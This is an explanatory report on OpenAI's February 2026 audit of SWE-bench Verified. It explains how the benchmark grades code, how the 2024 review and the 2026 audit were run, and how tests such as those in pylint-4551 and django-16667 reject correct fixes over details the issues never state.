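# OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models failed

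## How does SWE-bench Verified grade code, and how were its tasks chosen?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. Its 500 programming tasks come from the history of open-source Python projects, and most are small bug fixes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it in August 2024 with the researchers who had built SWE-bench, an earlier and larger set. AI developers soon began quoting their scores on it whenever they launched a major model. A programmer has already solved each task in the real project, and a computer grades the model's code by running the project's own tests on it.

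In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Experienced software engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve reliably, and they found at least 59.4% of them flawed, mostly because the tests reject correct code. People had already checked the benchmark's tasks by hand before this audit.

### One task from start to finish

Projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, keep a public list of issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, usually with new tests. If the maintainers like the change, they merge it. Each SWE-bench task is made from a merged pull request. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository (the project's code) as it stood just before the change. The programmer's code change,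 known as the gold patch, is the reference solution. The model sees neither the gold patch nor the new tests.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example task from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user passed the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` to `kernS`, a function that turns text into an algebraic expression, and Python stopped with an error because the function used a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The issue contains little more than a few lines of code and the error message. The model has to find the function, work out what went wrong and return a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. Finding the code to change is a substantial part of the work because the codebases in the original benchmark's sympy tasks average 678,000 lines.

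*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set out the grading procedure. A script restores the repository to its old state, installs it, adds the test files from the pull request, and then applies the model's patch. If the patch does not apply, the script tries to repair its formatting and applies it again. A patch that fails both times scores zero. Otherwise, the script runs the tests and records whether each one passes.

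The tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after a correct fix, so they check that the patch solves the problem in the issue. In the sympy task, one line does this by checking that `kernS` returns the expression 2x/(x−1) when given the text from the issue. Regression tests, which pass before the fix and must still pass after it, catch patches that fix one bug but cause another. The median task in the original benchmark has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, and the largest has 9,459 tests in total.

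A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a fail. Jimenez and colleagues named intermediate outcomes, such as "partially resolved" for a patch that breaks nothing but does not pass all the fail-to-pass tests. These outcomes earn no credit. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

This rule is sensible because half a bug fix may be useless. But a single unfair test can fail a correct patch, however many other tests the patch passes, and the final score doesn't show why it failed. The sympy task doesn't have this problem, because a programmer could either give the variable a value earlier in the function or rewrite the branch that skipped it, and both fixes would pass. One of the reviewers OpenAI hired in 2024 gave the task's test the highest rating for that reason.

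The model is not shown the tests or the gold patch while it works on a task, but both are in a public dataset. The SWE-bench documentation describes the gold patch with the advice "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

### Tests written for one change

Many pull requests come with much stricter tests than sympy's, and the original benchmark included them with little human checking. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test file. A script then split each pull request. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the gold patch. They ran the tests without the gold patch and again with it, and kept a task only if everything installed and ran and at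 least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

This procedure establishes that the gold patch passes the tests, but not that a different, equally correct patch would. The researchers recognized part of this problem. A test may call a function that the pull request itself created, and someone working from the issue alone could hardly guess the function's name. Jimenez and colleagues accepted that such a task might be impossible even for a human developer, so they ran the tests on the old code and dropped any task where Python reported the kinds of error that a missing name typically produces. The filter missed at least one task with this naming problem. That task entered the Verified set and became one of OpenAI's main examples in 2026.

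The programmers who wrote the tests were not at fault. Someone writing tests for a pull request can see the finished code and knows what the new function is called, what arguments it takes and how its error messages read. Testing those details is useful to the maintainers, who need to know that this change works and keeps working. Often the contributor and the maintainers have also agreed on the design in a discussion that started after the issue was written. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, says that pull-request tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to validate one specific change, not as a standard for every way of solving the problem. Jimenez and colleagues had counted it among the benchmark's strengths that models could depart from the original solution, but models can do so only as far as the tests allow.

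OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes a task whose hidden tests accept almost no solutions. The task is number 14520 from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer could reasonably make the setting work, remove it, or conclude that the behaviour was intended. The maintainers instead left the setting in place, unused, and added a deprecation warning, Python's standard notice that a feature will be removed in a later version. The hidden test uses `copy` and requires a warning that matches the maintainers' wording, including the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24. They settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model never sees. A model that made `copy` work would fail the test, and OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible.

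A test is overspecified if it would reject some reasonable, correct fix. In 2026 OpenAI divided such tests into narrow ones, which enforce an implementation detail that the issue doesn't state, and wide ones, which check functionality that the issue doesn't describe. Both kinds lower a model's score below its real ability. Weak tests raise the score by accepting wrong or incomplete fixes.

### The 2024 review

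In 2023, the best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of tasks, so it made little difference whether some of the rest were impossible. By August 2024 the top systems had reached 20%, and OpenAI's own testing had found tasks that looked hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. Some had tests that were too specific or had nothing to do with the issue, some had issues too vague to act on, and some had software environments so difficult to reproduce that tests failed whatever the model wrote. OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers dealt with the environments by building new grading software that runs each task in a container, a self-contained copy of the setup it needs, but the other two problems required human judgement.

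OpenAI had 93 software developers with Python experience review 1,699 tasks, a random sample of the original 2,294. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, which they used to test prospective reviewers. The reviewers did not have to be experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know the code. Three reviewers judged each task separately. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI who worked on the set, defended the expense in *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast. She said that understanding a patch in the context of the whole codebase is hard enough that each task needed three reviews, and perhaps more.

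OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told the reviewers to imagine an experienced engineer who has the code and the issue text but cannot ask anyone for clarification. The reviewers then rated the issue and the tests from 0 to 3 and explained each rating in writing.

| Rating | Is the issue clear? | Are the tests fair? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires | Every possible correct solution would pass |
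| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible reading | Most correct solutions would pass; an unusual one may fail |
| 2 | Vague, with room for more than one reading | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

The guide reminded reviewers that the people who wrote the tests had the gold patch in mind. It said problems were most likely when the tests used a function, variable or error message that the issue didn't mention. It gave the scikit-learn task as an example of bad practice, with a score of 2 for its issue and 3 for its tests. Reviewers also estimated how long a fix would take and flagged any other serious problem.

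For each question, OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings. It excluded a task if even one reviewer gave the issue or the tests a 2 or a 3, or if the task was flagged for another major problem. Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear issues and 61.1% had tests that might fail valid solutions. OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the tasks in all. These figures imply that at least 31% of the tasks had both faults.

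From the roughly 540 tasks that remained, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that reviewers expected to take more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500. The final set still leans towards quick tasks. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half the tasks come from one project, Django, a framework for building websites.

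OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified set with the same scaffold, the software that lets a model search and edit files. An easier mix of tasks could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest bands, where OpenAI had the most data. Unlike merely removing hard tasks, removing impossible ones would raise scores within a band.

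OpenAI expected its rule to remove some good tasks, and accepted this so that it could be more confident in the rest. But the rule couldn't catch a fault that all three reviewers missed. If each reviewer independently had an even chance of spotting a particular fault, all three would miss it one time in eight. By design, a task could also stay in with a score of 1 for its tests, meaning that an unusual but correct solution might fail. The reviewers' instructions included the issue, the gold patch and the tests, but no serious attempt by a capable model to compare with them. Olivia Watkins, a researcher on OpenAI's evaluations team, told Latent Space that faults are much easier to find with such an attempt in hand.

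### Why OpenAI looked again

For a year, the Verified set separated stronger models from weaker ones. The best score rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024 to 74.9% in August 2025, the figure in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Because of this slowdown, OpenAI opened its account of the audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), by asking whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset.

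The six-point gain is inexact because OpenAI left 23 of the 500 tasks out of GPT-5's score. The solutions to those tasks did not reliably pass on OpenAI's machines. If the 23 tasks counted as failures, GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5%, and the gain to 80.9% could be as large as nine points. Even a nine-point gain would be a sharp slowdown after a rise of nearly 40 points in the year before.

Progress could slow even if the tasks were sound, because the last unsolved tasks would probably be the hardest, and at 80.9% only about 95 remain. In June 2025, the outside analysts Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, which would have left the models plenty of fair tasks still to solve. Yet the leading models' scores were so close that even a small number of bad tasks could affect their ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 77.9%, three points, or 15 tasks, behind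 Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified as part of its work on the Preparedness Framework, its public scheme for tracking AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. Watkins listed the areas the framework covered in early 2026 as biological risk, cybersecurity, and research automation and model autonomy. Coding matters most to the last of these, since a model must be able to write software without help to automate AI research. In 2024, a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key part of how OpenAI defined "Medium" risk for model autonomy, and SWE-bench was one of several evaluations it used to judge whether a model had reached that level.

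For that purpose, unfair failures are a safety problem. If the tests reject a model's correct fixes, its score understates what it can do on its own, and the company may decide that a risk level is further away than it is. In 2024, OpenAI concluded that the original SWE-bench systematically underestimated models, and it created the Verified set to fix this. Any unfair tests still in that set would cause the same error on a smaller scale. Contamination, a model's exposure during training to the benchmark's problems or solutions, can also make scores too high. Because both errors can occur at once, a score of 80% might be too low or too high, and the only way to find out was to go through the failed tasks one by one.

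## How did OpenAI carry out the audit, and what did it count?

OpenAI ran o3, a reasoning model it had released in April 2025, on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and a second team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI counted 82 of the 138 tasks as seriously flawed.

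OpenAI described the method in only a few sentences of its post. Watkins and Glaese added some details in their Latent Space interview, but OpenAI has left out several facts that affect how to interpret the result.

### Choosing the 138 tasks

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a single failure could be bad luck. Running the model 64 times on each task removes most of that luck. For 500 tasks, that is 32,000 attempts. If o3 had a one-in-twenty chance of solving a task on each run, it would fail all 64 runs only about 4% of the time.

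OpenAI did not publish its cut-off for "consistently". If o3 had to solve a task in all 64 runs to keep it out of the audit, a task that o3 solves 99% of the time would still have a 47% chance of being audited. The audited set would then include many tasks that o3 nearly always solves. With a lower cut-off, such as half the runs, the set would contain only tasks that o3 usually fails.

The cut-off was probably looser than 64 out of 64, judging by o3's launch score. Beebom, a technology news site, reported that o3 scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified. If o3 had solved the other 362 tasks in every audit run, it would have averaged at least 72.4%. The launch score covers only 477 of the 500 tasks, but even if all 23 missing tasks were among the 362, the minimum would be 71.1%. This evidence is weak, since a change in scaffold or settings between the launch and the audit could easily move a score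 by two or three points.

OpenAI's staff have also described the selection in different ways. The post's summary refers to tasks that "models often failed to solve", while its method section refers only to o3. In the Latent Space interview, Watkins described the tasks as problems o3 couldn't solve reliably, but Glaese spoke of problems that no model seemed to solve. The method section is the most specific account, and its description could include tasks that o3 solved in some runs.

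OpenAI didn't explain why it used o3 when it had several stronger models by February 2026. The timing of the review is a likely reason. Watkins recalled that when GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, colleagues found it solving tasks from a set they already considered very hard to solve fairly. That suggests much of the review was finished by then.

### Six reviewers and a second team

At least six engineers reviewed each of the audit's 138 tasks, making at least 828 reviews in total. The 2024 campaign involved about 5,100 reviews, three for each of 1,699 tasks. Each audited task therefore had at least twice as many reviewers as in 2024.

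In the 2024 review, one serious objection was enough to exclude a task, whereas in 2026 one objection only sent the task to the second team. The stricter 2024 rule made sense for building a benchmark, because OpenAI had plenty of tasks and lost little by throwing out a good one. In an audit, that rule would overstate the number of flawed tasks, because every mistaken objection would add to the count.

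Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone will wrongly object to a fair task. If each engineer wrongly objected to 10% of fair tasks, three engineers working independently would raise at least one objection to 27% of them, and six would raise at least one to 47%. The second team's job was to catch these mistakes, so its strictness matters. OpenAI didn't report how many objections that team rejected, or whether its members read the first team's reasoning before deciding.

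OpenAI mentioned no second check for tasks that all the engineers had passed, so any flaw they all missed would have gone uncounted. This is a good reason to treat the result as a minimum, as OpenAI did in its summary with "at least 59.4%".

### The 82 flawed tasks

OpenAI published its results as percentages of the 138 tasks. According to Latent Space's notes on the interview, 49 tasks had narrow tests and 26 had wide tests. The remaining counts can be calculated from the percentages.

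| What the review found | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce a detail the issue never states | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check functionality the issue never describes | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious problems | 7 | 5.1% |
| **All flawed tasks** | **82** | **59.4%** |
| No confirmed flaw | 56 | 40.6% |

The counts for the three kinds of flaw add up to 82, so OpenAI must have put each task in a single category. A task with both narrow and wide tests would be counted only once, so either flaw could be more common than the table shows. In the July 2026 audit of another benchmark, OpenAI let reviewers give a task several labels.

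OpenAI wrote only that the seven tasks with other problems didn't fit its two main categories. The 56 tasks without a confirmed flaw may be fair but too hard for o3, or the reviewers may have missed their flaws. The audit was also poorly suited to finding weak tests. o3 would be less likely to fail a task whose tests accept wrong code, so OpenAI would be less likely to review it.

OpenAI described the 59.4% in two ways. In the summary, it wrote that these tasks have "flawed test cases that reject functionally correct submissions". In the section on method, it wrote that they have "material issues in test design and/or problem description" that make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The second description also covers tasks where the fault is in the issue text, not the tests.

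The published breakdown supports the summary's wording for the 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests, which are 54.3% of the audited set. The other seven tasks may or may not have tests that reject correct code. The difference is small, but *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) repeated the summary's version when introducing its automatic detector for overspecified tests.

The claim that the tasks are extremely difficult or impossible needs more support than OpenAI gave it. A test can reject some correct fixes and still be easy to pass, if most programmers would happen to write a fix it accepts. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks with such tests in SWE-bench Verified. Both AI models in their detector flagged the tests for requiring one choice among several, such as a particular error message or list order, yet at least 90% of the leading AI systems had solved each task. The 82 tasks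 in OpenAI's audit are probably harder than these, because o3 failed them at least some of the time. But OpenAI didn't publish o3's success rates, so readers can't distinguish a task o3 solved in half its runs from one it never solved.

### Why the 2024 reviewers missed the flaws

All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 review, so none of the three developers who looked at each one had rated its tests 2 or 3.

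The reviewers would have missed some flaws by chance. If each reviewer has an even chance of spotting a flaw, three reviewers will all miss one flaw in eight, and six will all miss one in 64. In 2024 at least one reviewer objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks, or about 1,040 of the 1,699. If those were seven-eighths of the tasks with unfair tests, the reviewers missed about 150 more. This estimate is rough because some of the objections were probably mistaken and OpenAI would have excluded some of the 150 for other reasons. Still, dozens of flawed tasks could have survived even if every reviewer was careful.

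Reviewers often disagree about whether a test is fair. In *SPICE*, Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's public ratings to calculate how well the 2024 reviewers agreed. Their agreement was 0.41 on the fairness of tests and a little over 0.2 on the clarity of issues, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on such ratings.

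Bhatia and colleagues then applied OpenAI's criteria themselves, with seven software engineering researchers rating 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection built for training models. They spent 20 to 40 minutes on a typical task and often needed up to two hours to get used to a new project. Their weekly agreement on tests never rose above 0.39. It was highest in the first week, when many of the tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest when the tasks came from a project they didn't know well. This fits Glaese's remark that a reviewer has to understand a patch in the context of the whole codebase.

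In other cases, a reviewer may have noticed the fault but rated it only 1, which was too low to exclude the task. The 2026 engineers may have called the same test narrow. OpenAI did not name the 82 tasks, so outsiders cannot look up the old ratings to see how often this happened.

Watkins's explanation was that flaws are much easier to find when reviewers can see a model's solution. She told Latent Space that she believed the 2026 reviewers could, but said colleagues had done most of the work. OpenAI's post doesn't mention what the reviewers saw. Glaese agreed that the audit differed from the 2024 one and called it a "deeper dive" into why models were failing.

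A model's failed solution would help a reviewer find narrow tests. The 2024 reviewers had only the gold patch to compare with the tests, and the two fit together because the same programmer usually wrote both. To find a narrow test, a reviewer had to think of another correct solution, often in an unfamiliar codebase, and work out whether every test would accept it. The difficulty of doing this may be why faults survived even though OpenAI's instructions had warned reviewers about tests that depend on names missing from the issue. A model's failed attempt supplies another solution, and the test log shows where it failed, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the attempt was reasonable.

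The models available in 2024 would have been much less help in finding these problems, although the interviewer suggested that OpenAI could have caught them all then. GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the Verified tasks, and most of its failures were probably its own mistakes. Reviewers would have had to read hundreds of bad patches to find the few that the tests had wrongly rejected.

A later project offers some independent support for Watkins's explanation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement in February 2026. An AI model first compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. This review, followed by a human check, flagged 161 of the 731 tasks. The researchers then had AI agents attempt every task and examined the failures, which flagged 54 tasks, including 39 whose flaws the first review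 had missed. The first review had flagged 146 tasks that the second didn't, which suggests that a thorough audit needs both methods.

Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges found overspecified tests about as well with the gold patch as without it, so seeing the patch may not have been what misled the 2024 reviewers. But a reference solution may affect AI judges and people differently, and the tasks in this experiment were clear-cut cases.

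Showing reviewers a failed attempt can make them too quick to blame the tests, because a patch can look right and still contain a subtle mistake. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI had reviewers judge each task for themselves before they looked at any record of the model's work. It described no such precaution for the February audit.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks by two AI models, used a stricter standard than OpenAI's audit. To conclude that a task's tests were unfair, the auditors had to produce an alternative fix and run the tests to show that it failed. They still had to judge whether that fix was a reasonable solution. They weren't shown how often models had solved the task, so a low success rate couldn't influence them. The auditors found 1,091 tasks with unfair tests, though for 128 of these only one of the two models concluded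 that the tests were unfair. OpenAI didn't publish a comparable count of disagreements among its engineers.

### What OpenAI did not publish

In 2024, OpenAI released the reviewers' ratings and instructions, which let Bhatia and colleagues measure how much the reviewers agreed. In 2026 it released neither, and it didn't report an agreement rate, list the 138 tasks, or give the verdict on each one. The post names one task with narrow tests, pylint 4551, and one with wide tests, sympy 18199, and it discusses a third, Django 14725, in connection with contamination. It doesn't name the other flawed tasks.

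In November 2026, Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about coding benchmarks, criticized OpenAI for publishing its findings "but not the per-task labels". In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argued that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, meaning a record of what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the developers did to limit leaks. He also wanted a separate score for any part of a benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He pointed out that OpenAI had turned against two benchmarks in 2026 without producing an audit trail for either.

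OpenAI published an outline of its method and two worked examples. But Ganhotra is right about the labels, which OpenAI withheld without giving a reason. It may have worried about contamination, since future models could learn what the hidden tests require from a detailed explanation of each flaw, but a plain list of task numbers would reveal very little.

Without that list, outsiders can't check individual verdicts or use them to test their own tools. Aggarwal and Hu needed examples of overspecified tests to measure how well their detector worked, and they noted that such examples are scarce. They used 112 tasks that OpenAI had excluded in 2024 and 75 from SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's engineers had found narrow or wide tests in 75 other tasks, which would have been a more direct check because they come from SWE-bench Verified itself.

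Wang, Xu and He (2026) had the same difficulty in *PAIChecker*, which presents a tool for finding pull requests that don't match their paired issues. They compared its results with those of Bhatia and colleagues' tool on 644 shared tasks and found that both tools had flagged 78 of them. They could also examine individual disagreements, such as a task that only Bhatia and colleagues' tool had flagged because of a naming difference that Wang, Xu and He considered harmless. For OpenAI's audit, they compared only the kinds of flaw.

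A list would also let anyone recalculate existing scores without the 82 tasks, since many developers have published their systems' results for each task. To check the verdicts, outsiders would also need o3's patches. OpenAI has up to 8,832 of them for the audited tasks, and a single correct patch that the tests reject would confirm that a task is unfair.

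## How can a test reject correct code over a detail nobody stated?

A programmer fixing a bug makes many small choices that the bug report doesn't specify, such as what to name a new function or what to return when the input is bad. A test that checks one of these choices will fail anyone who chose differently, even if their code fixes the bug. OpenAI calls such tests narrow, and they were the most common flaw in its 2026 audit.

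### A function name the issue never gives

OpenAI's example is the task pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and comes with pyreverse, a program that diagrams the classes in a project. Each class is a box that lists its attributes and, where pyreverse can work them out, their types. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers add to Python code to show what type a value should have. In the user's example, a class takes a parameter written `a: str = None`, meaning that `a` should be text but has no value by default, and stores it as an attribute. The user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

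Pyreverse missed the hint because it guessed types from values. In Pylint's code from before the fix, the function that handles attributes calls `node.infer()`, which traces the values an attribute could hold. In the example, the only value to find is the default, `None`, which is no help to someone reading the diagram. A programmer could fix this by looking for a hint first:

```python
hint = declared_type(node)
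values = {hint} if hint else set(node.infer())
```

Here `declared_type` is a new helper function that would find the `str` in the example. With a matching change to the code that prints the labels, the diagram would show `a : str`, which is what the user wanted apart from the spelling.

This fix would score zero. The hidden test file imports three functions from pyreverse's `utils` module: `get_annotation`, `get_visibility` and `infer_node`. The programmer named the helper `declared_type` instead of `get_annotation`, so the import fails with an `ImportError`. Pytest, the program that runs the tests, has to load the whole file before it can run any test in it, so it runs none of them. The grading script then counts every missing test as a fail.

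The test fails with an import error on the old code, on a wrong fix, and on a correct fix that uses a different name, so the result can't be used to judge whether the diagrams are right.

A copy of the test file from shortly after Pylint merged the change contains 18 test cases. Only two check the diagrams, and 12 call the two new functions directly. The other four check `get_visibility`, which already existed and worked. They still fail on the old code because of the import error, so they count as fail-to-pass tests under the benchmark's rules.

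OpenAI acknowledges that a model might guess the name `get_annotation`. The module already has a `get_visibility`, and "annotation" is the usual Python word for a type hint. But the tests' import would still fail unless the model also put a function called `infer_node` in the same module. The tests then read a `name` attribute from the value `get_annotation` returns, so a function that returned plain text would fail. For `a: str = None`, they expect the label `Optional[str]` (text or nothing), so a function that gave the label `str` would also fail.

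The model is given only the original post of the GitHub issue, *Use Python type hints for UML generation*. The discussion below it would have helped a little with the label, because one commenter pointed out that the type hint in the user's example was wrong, and another agreed. It would not have helped with the names, because nobody mentioned `get_annotation` or `infer_node`. When a volunteer asked for design guidance, the reply suggested reading pyreverse's code and a recent change to it.

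The names came from tidying up the code. The old code called `node.infer()` in two places, and the contributor who wrote the fix replaced both calls with one reusable function in `utils`. He also put the code for reading hints there and wrote tests for the new functions. This is good engineering, but the diagrams could look the same without it. After the merge, a user judged the change by its output, writing on GitHub that the case from the first post seemed to work and then asking about how the diagram showed related classes.

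A fairer test would run pyreverse on the user's example and check that the type appears in the diagram. The two diagram tests nearly do this, but they compare the whole diagram with a stored copy, so they might still reject a slightly different label.

### An exact return value

In django-16667, the test file loads normally and the test runs the code that had the bug, but the test accepts only one answer. Aggarwal and Hu use this task as an example of an overspecified test. The task is in SWE-bench Verified, though OpenAI has not said whether it was among the 138 tasks in the 2026 audit.

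The task concerns `SelectDateWidget`, the part of Django that shows a date on a web form as three drop-down boxes. Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that any visitor could crash the page by typing the year 1234567821345678, which the drop-down box doesn't offer, into the web address. Python's date function raises an `OverflowError` for such a large number, and the widget didn't catch it. Slak supplied a sample form, the address, the error message and the faulty line of code, but didn't say what the widget should return instead.

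An obvious fix is to treat the huge number like any other invalid date. When someone submits 30 February, the widget returns the submitted values. Doing the same here would return "1234567821345678-1-1" and stop the page from crashing, but this fix fails the hidden test, which requires exactly "0-0-0".

The difference hardly matters to anyone using the form. Neither string is a real date, so Django should reject both. Slak's sample page, which prints "ok" for a valid date and "not ok" for an invalid one, would print "not ok" for both.

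The boxes would probably look the same too. In *SelectDateWidget clears date and month if year is not selected*, tpazderka explained that the widget clears all three boxes when the returned string doesn't match a set pattern. The pattern a contributor proposed in reply allows a year of four digits or a single 0. A 16-digit year doesn't match, so the widget would clear the boxes, and "0-0-0" also means nothing is selected.

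Some fixes that stop the crash should still fail. The widget returns Python's empty value, `None`, when nobody has supplied a date. If a fix also returned `None` for the huge year, a form with an optional date might accept the bad input as a blank. A test could catch this mistake by submitting Slak's address and checking that the form reports an invalid date, without requiring "0-0-0".

### Five kinds of unstated detail

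The examples that OpenAI and Aggarwal and Hu give fall into five kinds.

| Unstated detail | What the task is about | What the test requires | A correct fix that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Showing type hints in diagrams (pylint-4551) | Functions called `get_annotation` and `infer_node` | The same feature with other function names |
| Return value | Stopping a date widget from crashing (django-16667) | The string "0-0-0" | Returning the submitted values |
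| Message wording | A setting that has no effect (scikit-learn-14520) | A warning that matches the maintainers' text | The same warning in other words |
| Order | A list with duplicates removed | One fixed order | The same items in another order |
| Internal state | Restoring a length limit to a login form's HTML (django-11790) | The number 255 stored inside the widget | Storing the text "255" |

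The only task in the table that isn't in SWE-bench Verified is scikit-learn-14520, which OpenAI excluded in 2024. An unstated name can also make correct code fail without breaking an import. In django-14725, for instance, the tests use a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly require.

In django-11790, a user wanted the username box on the login form to include the HTML attribute `maxlength` again, which tells the browser how much text to allow. The test checks that the limit stored inside the widget equals the number 255, and doesn't check the HTML. Django's own text fields store this limit as text. A fix that does the same sends the browser the same HTML but fails the test, because Python treats the number 255 and the text "255" as different values.

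Some of these details are much easier to match by luck than others. A list of three items has only six possible orders, and one is usually the obvious choice, but an error message could have almost any wording.

How much a reviewer can learn from a failed run also depends on the unstated detail. If the date widget returns a string other than the expected "0-0-0", the test log can show both strings, and the reviewer can see that the page no longer crashes. The log for pylint-4551 contains only an import error, so the reviewer has to read the code or run pyreverse to find out whether the model's fix works.

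### What should a good engineer infer?

A benchmark can reasonably test some things the issue doesn't mention. No bug report covers everything, and engineers fill the gaps by reading the surrounding code and following its conventions. A model that can't do this is worse at programming and should score lower.

Aggarwal and Hu give an invented example of a fair test. A user reports that `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 when it should return 3.0, and the test also checks that `round_half(-2.5)` returns −3.0. The user doesn't mention negative numbers, but a programmer who fixed only the positive case would have left half the bug in place. Aggarwal and Hu also consider it fair for a test to expect a standard type of error, or behaviour that matches an existing pattern in the code.

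This argument can't justify every unstated requirement, because engineers in a real project get feedback. If Pylint's maintainers had wanted the helper to be called `get_annotation`, they could have said so when they reviewed the change, and renaming it would have taken a minute. A model taking the benchmark gets no such comment. It would be too harsh to fail it for missing a detail merely because a good engineer could have thought of it, since that engineer might just as sensibly have done something else.

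Aggarwal and Hu consider a test fair if it would pass every reasonable, correct fix that competent developers on the project might write after reading the issue, without seeing the tests or the original fix. Rejecting a contrived solution, or one that repairs only the exact example in the issue, doesn't make a test unfair.

A reviewer lists everything the tests require and decides whether each requirement is determined by the issue, by convention or existing code, or by neither. For each requirement in the last group, the reviewer tries to describe a reasonable fix that would violate it. If there is one, the test is overspecified.

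In pylint-4551, the existing `get_visibility` suggests a style for naming functions, but a programmer couldn't tell from the issue or the old code that the fix needs a separate function for reading hints, let alone a second one called `infer_node`. The `declared_type` fix is reasonable but still fails. Adding the new logic to the existing code without creating any function would fail too.

Django-16667 is harder because Django's history supports two answers. One is "0-0-0", since the widget already uses 0 for a year that nobody has selected. A developer could treat an impossible number as no selection, and "0-0-0" would be a natural way to write that.

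But Django's developers had also decided that the widget shouldn't discard bad dates. In Django's *SelectDateWidget doesn't display erroneous values*, a user reported that the widget went blank after someone entered 30 February, and called this a bug because most other widgets behaved differently. The developers accepted the report and fixed the bug. Django's documentation page *Class SelectDateWidget* says the widget can correctly display invalid dates such as 31 February. A developer who followed this precedent would return the submitted values and fail the test. Both that choice and "0-0-0" are sensible, so the test is overspecified.

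The two AI models that Aggarwal and Hu used to judge tests couldn't see the rest of the project's code. The researchers list this as a limitation, since an existing convention might settle a detail that seems unspecified. In this case, the project's history strengthens the judgement that the test is too strict.

Sometimes a test contradicts what the user wrote. In pylint-4661, the user wanted pylint to stop keeping its data in a folder called `.pylint.d` and to follow a Linux standard on where programs store files. The issue gives `~/.local/share/` as the place for data, but the test requires the folder for cached files, which are temporary copies a program can recreate. Someone who knew the standard well might argue that pylint's files belong in the cache folder, but a programmer who used the location in the issue would fail. None of the 30 leading AI systems whose results Aggarwal and Hu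 examined had solved the task.

The test that requires a fixed order for a list without duplicates is a borderline case. In 2024, all three of OpenAI's reviewers found nothing wrong with the task's tests, and nearly all the leading systems pass them with noticeably different code. The expected order is evidently a natural choice, perhaps because the items were already in that order.

The quickest way to remove duplicates from a Python list is to turn it into a set, which doesn't preserve the order. If other code or a person reading the list relies on the order, the test should reject code that loses it. Otherwise, the code is correct and the test wrongly rejects it.

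Under Aggarwal and Hu's rule, this test is overspecified if the quick fix is reasonable, because rejecting one reasonable fix is enough, even if most developers would choose the order the test expects. In February 2026, OpenAI described narrow tests as ones that reject "many functionally correct submissions", which is a stricter condition. Its 2024 scale also allowed a test that only an unusual solution would fail. The list test is acceptable by either of OpenAI's standards.

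Pylint-4551 is unfair by all of these standards, because very few people working from the issue alone would come up with both function names. Django-16667 is overspecified by Aggarwal and Hu's rule. Whether it also rejects "many" correct fixes depends on how often programmers would return the submitted values, a figure that neither OpenAI nor Aggarwal and Hu have published.

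## How can a test demand work the task never described?

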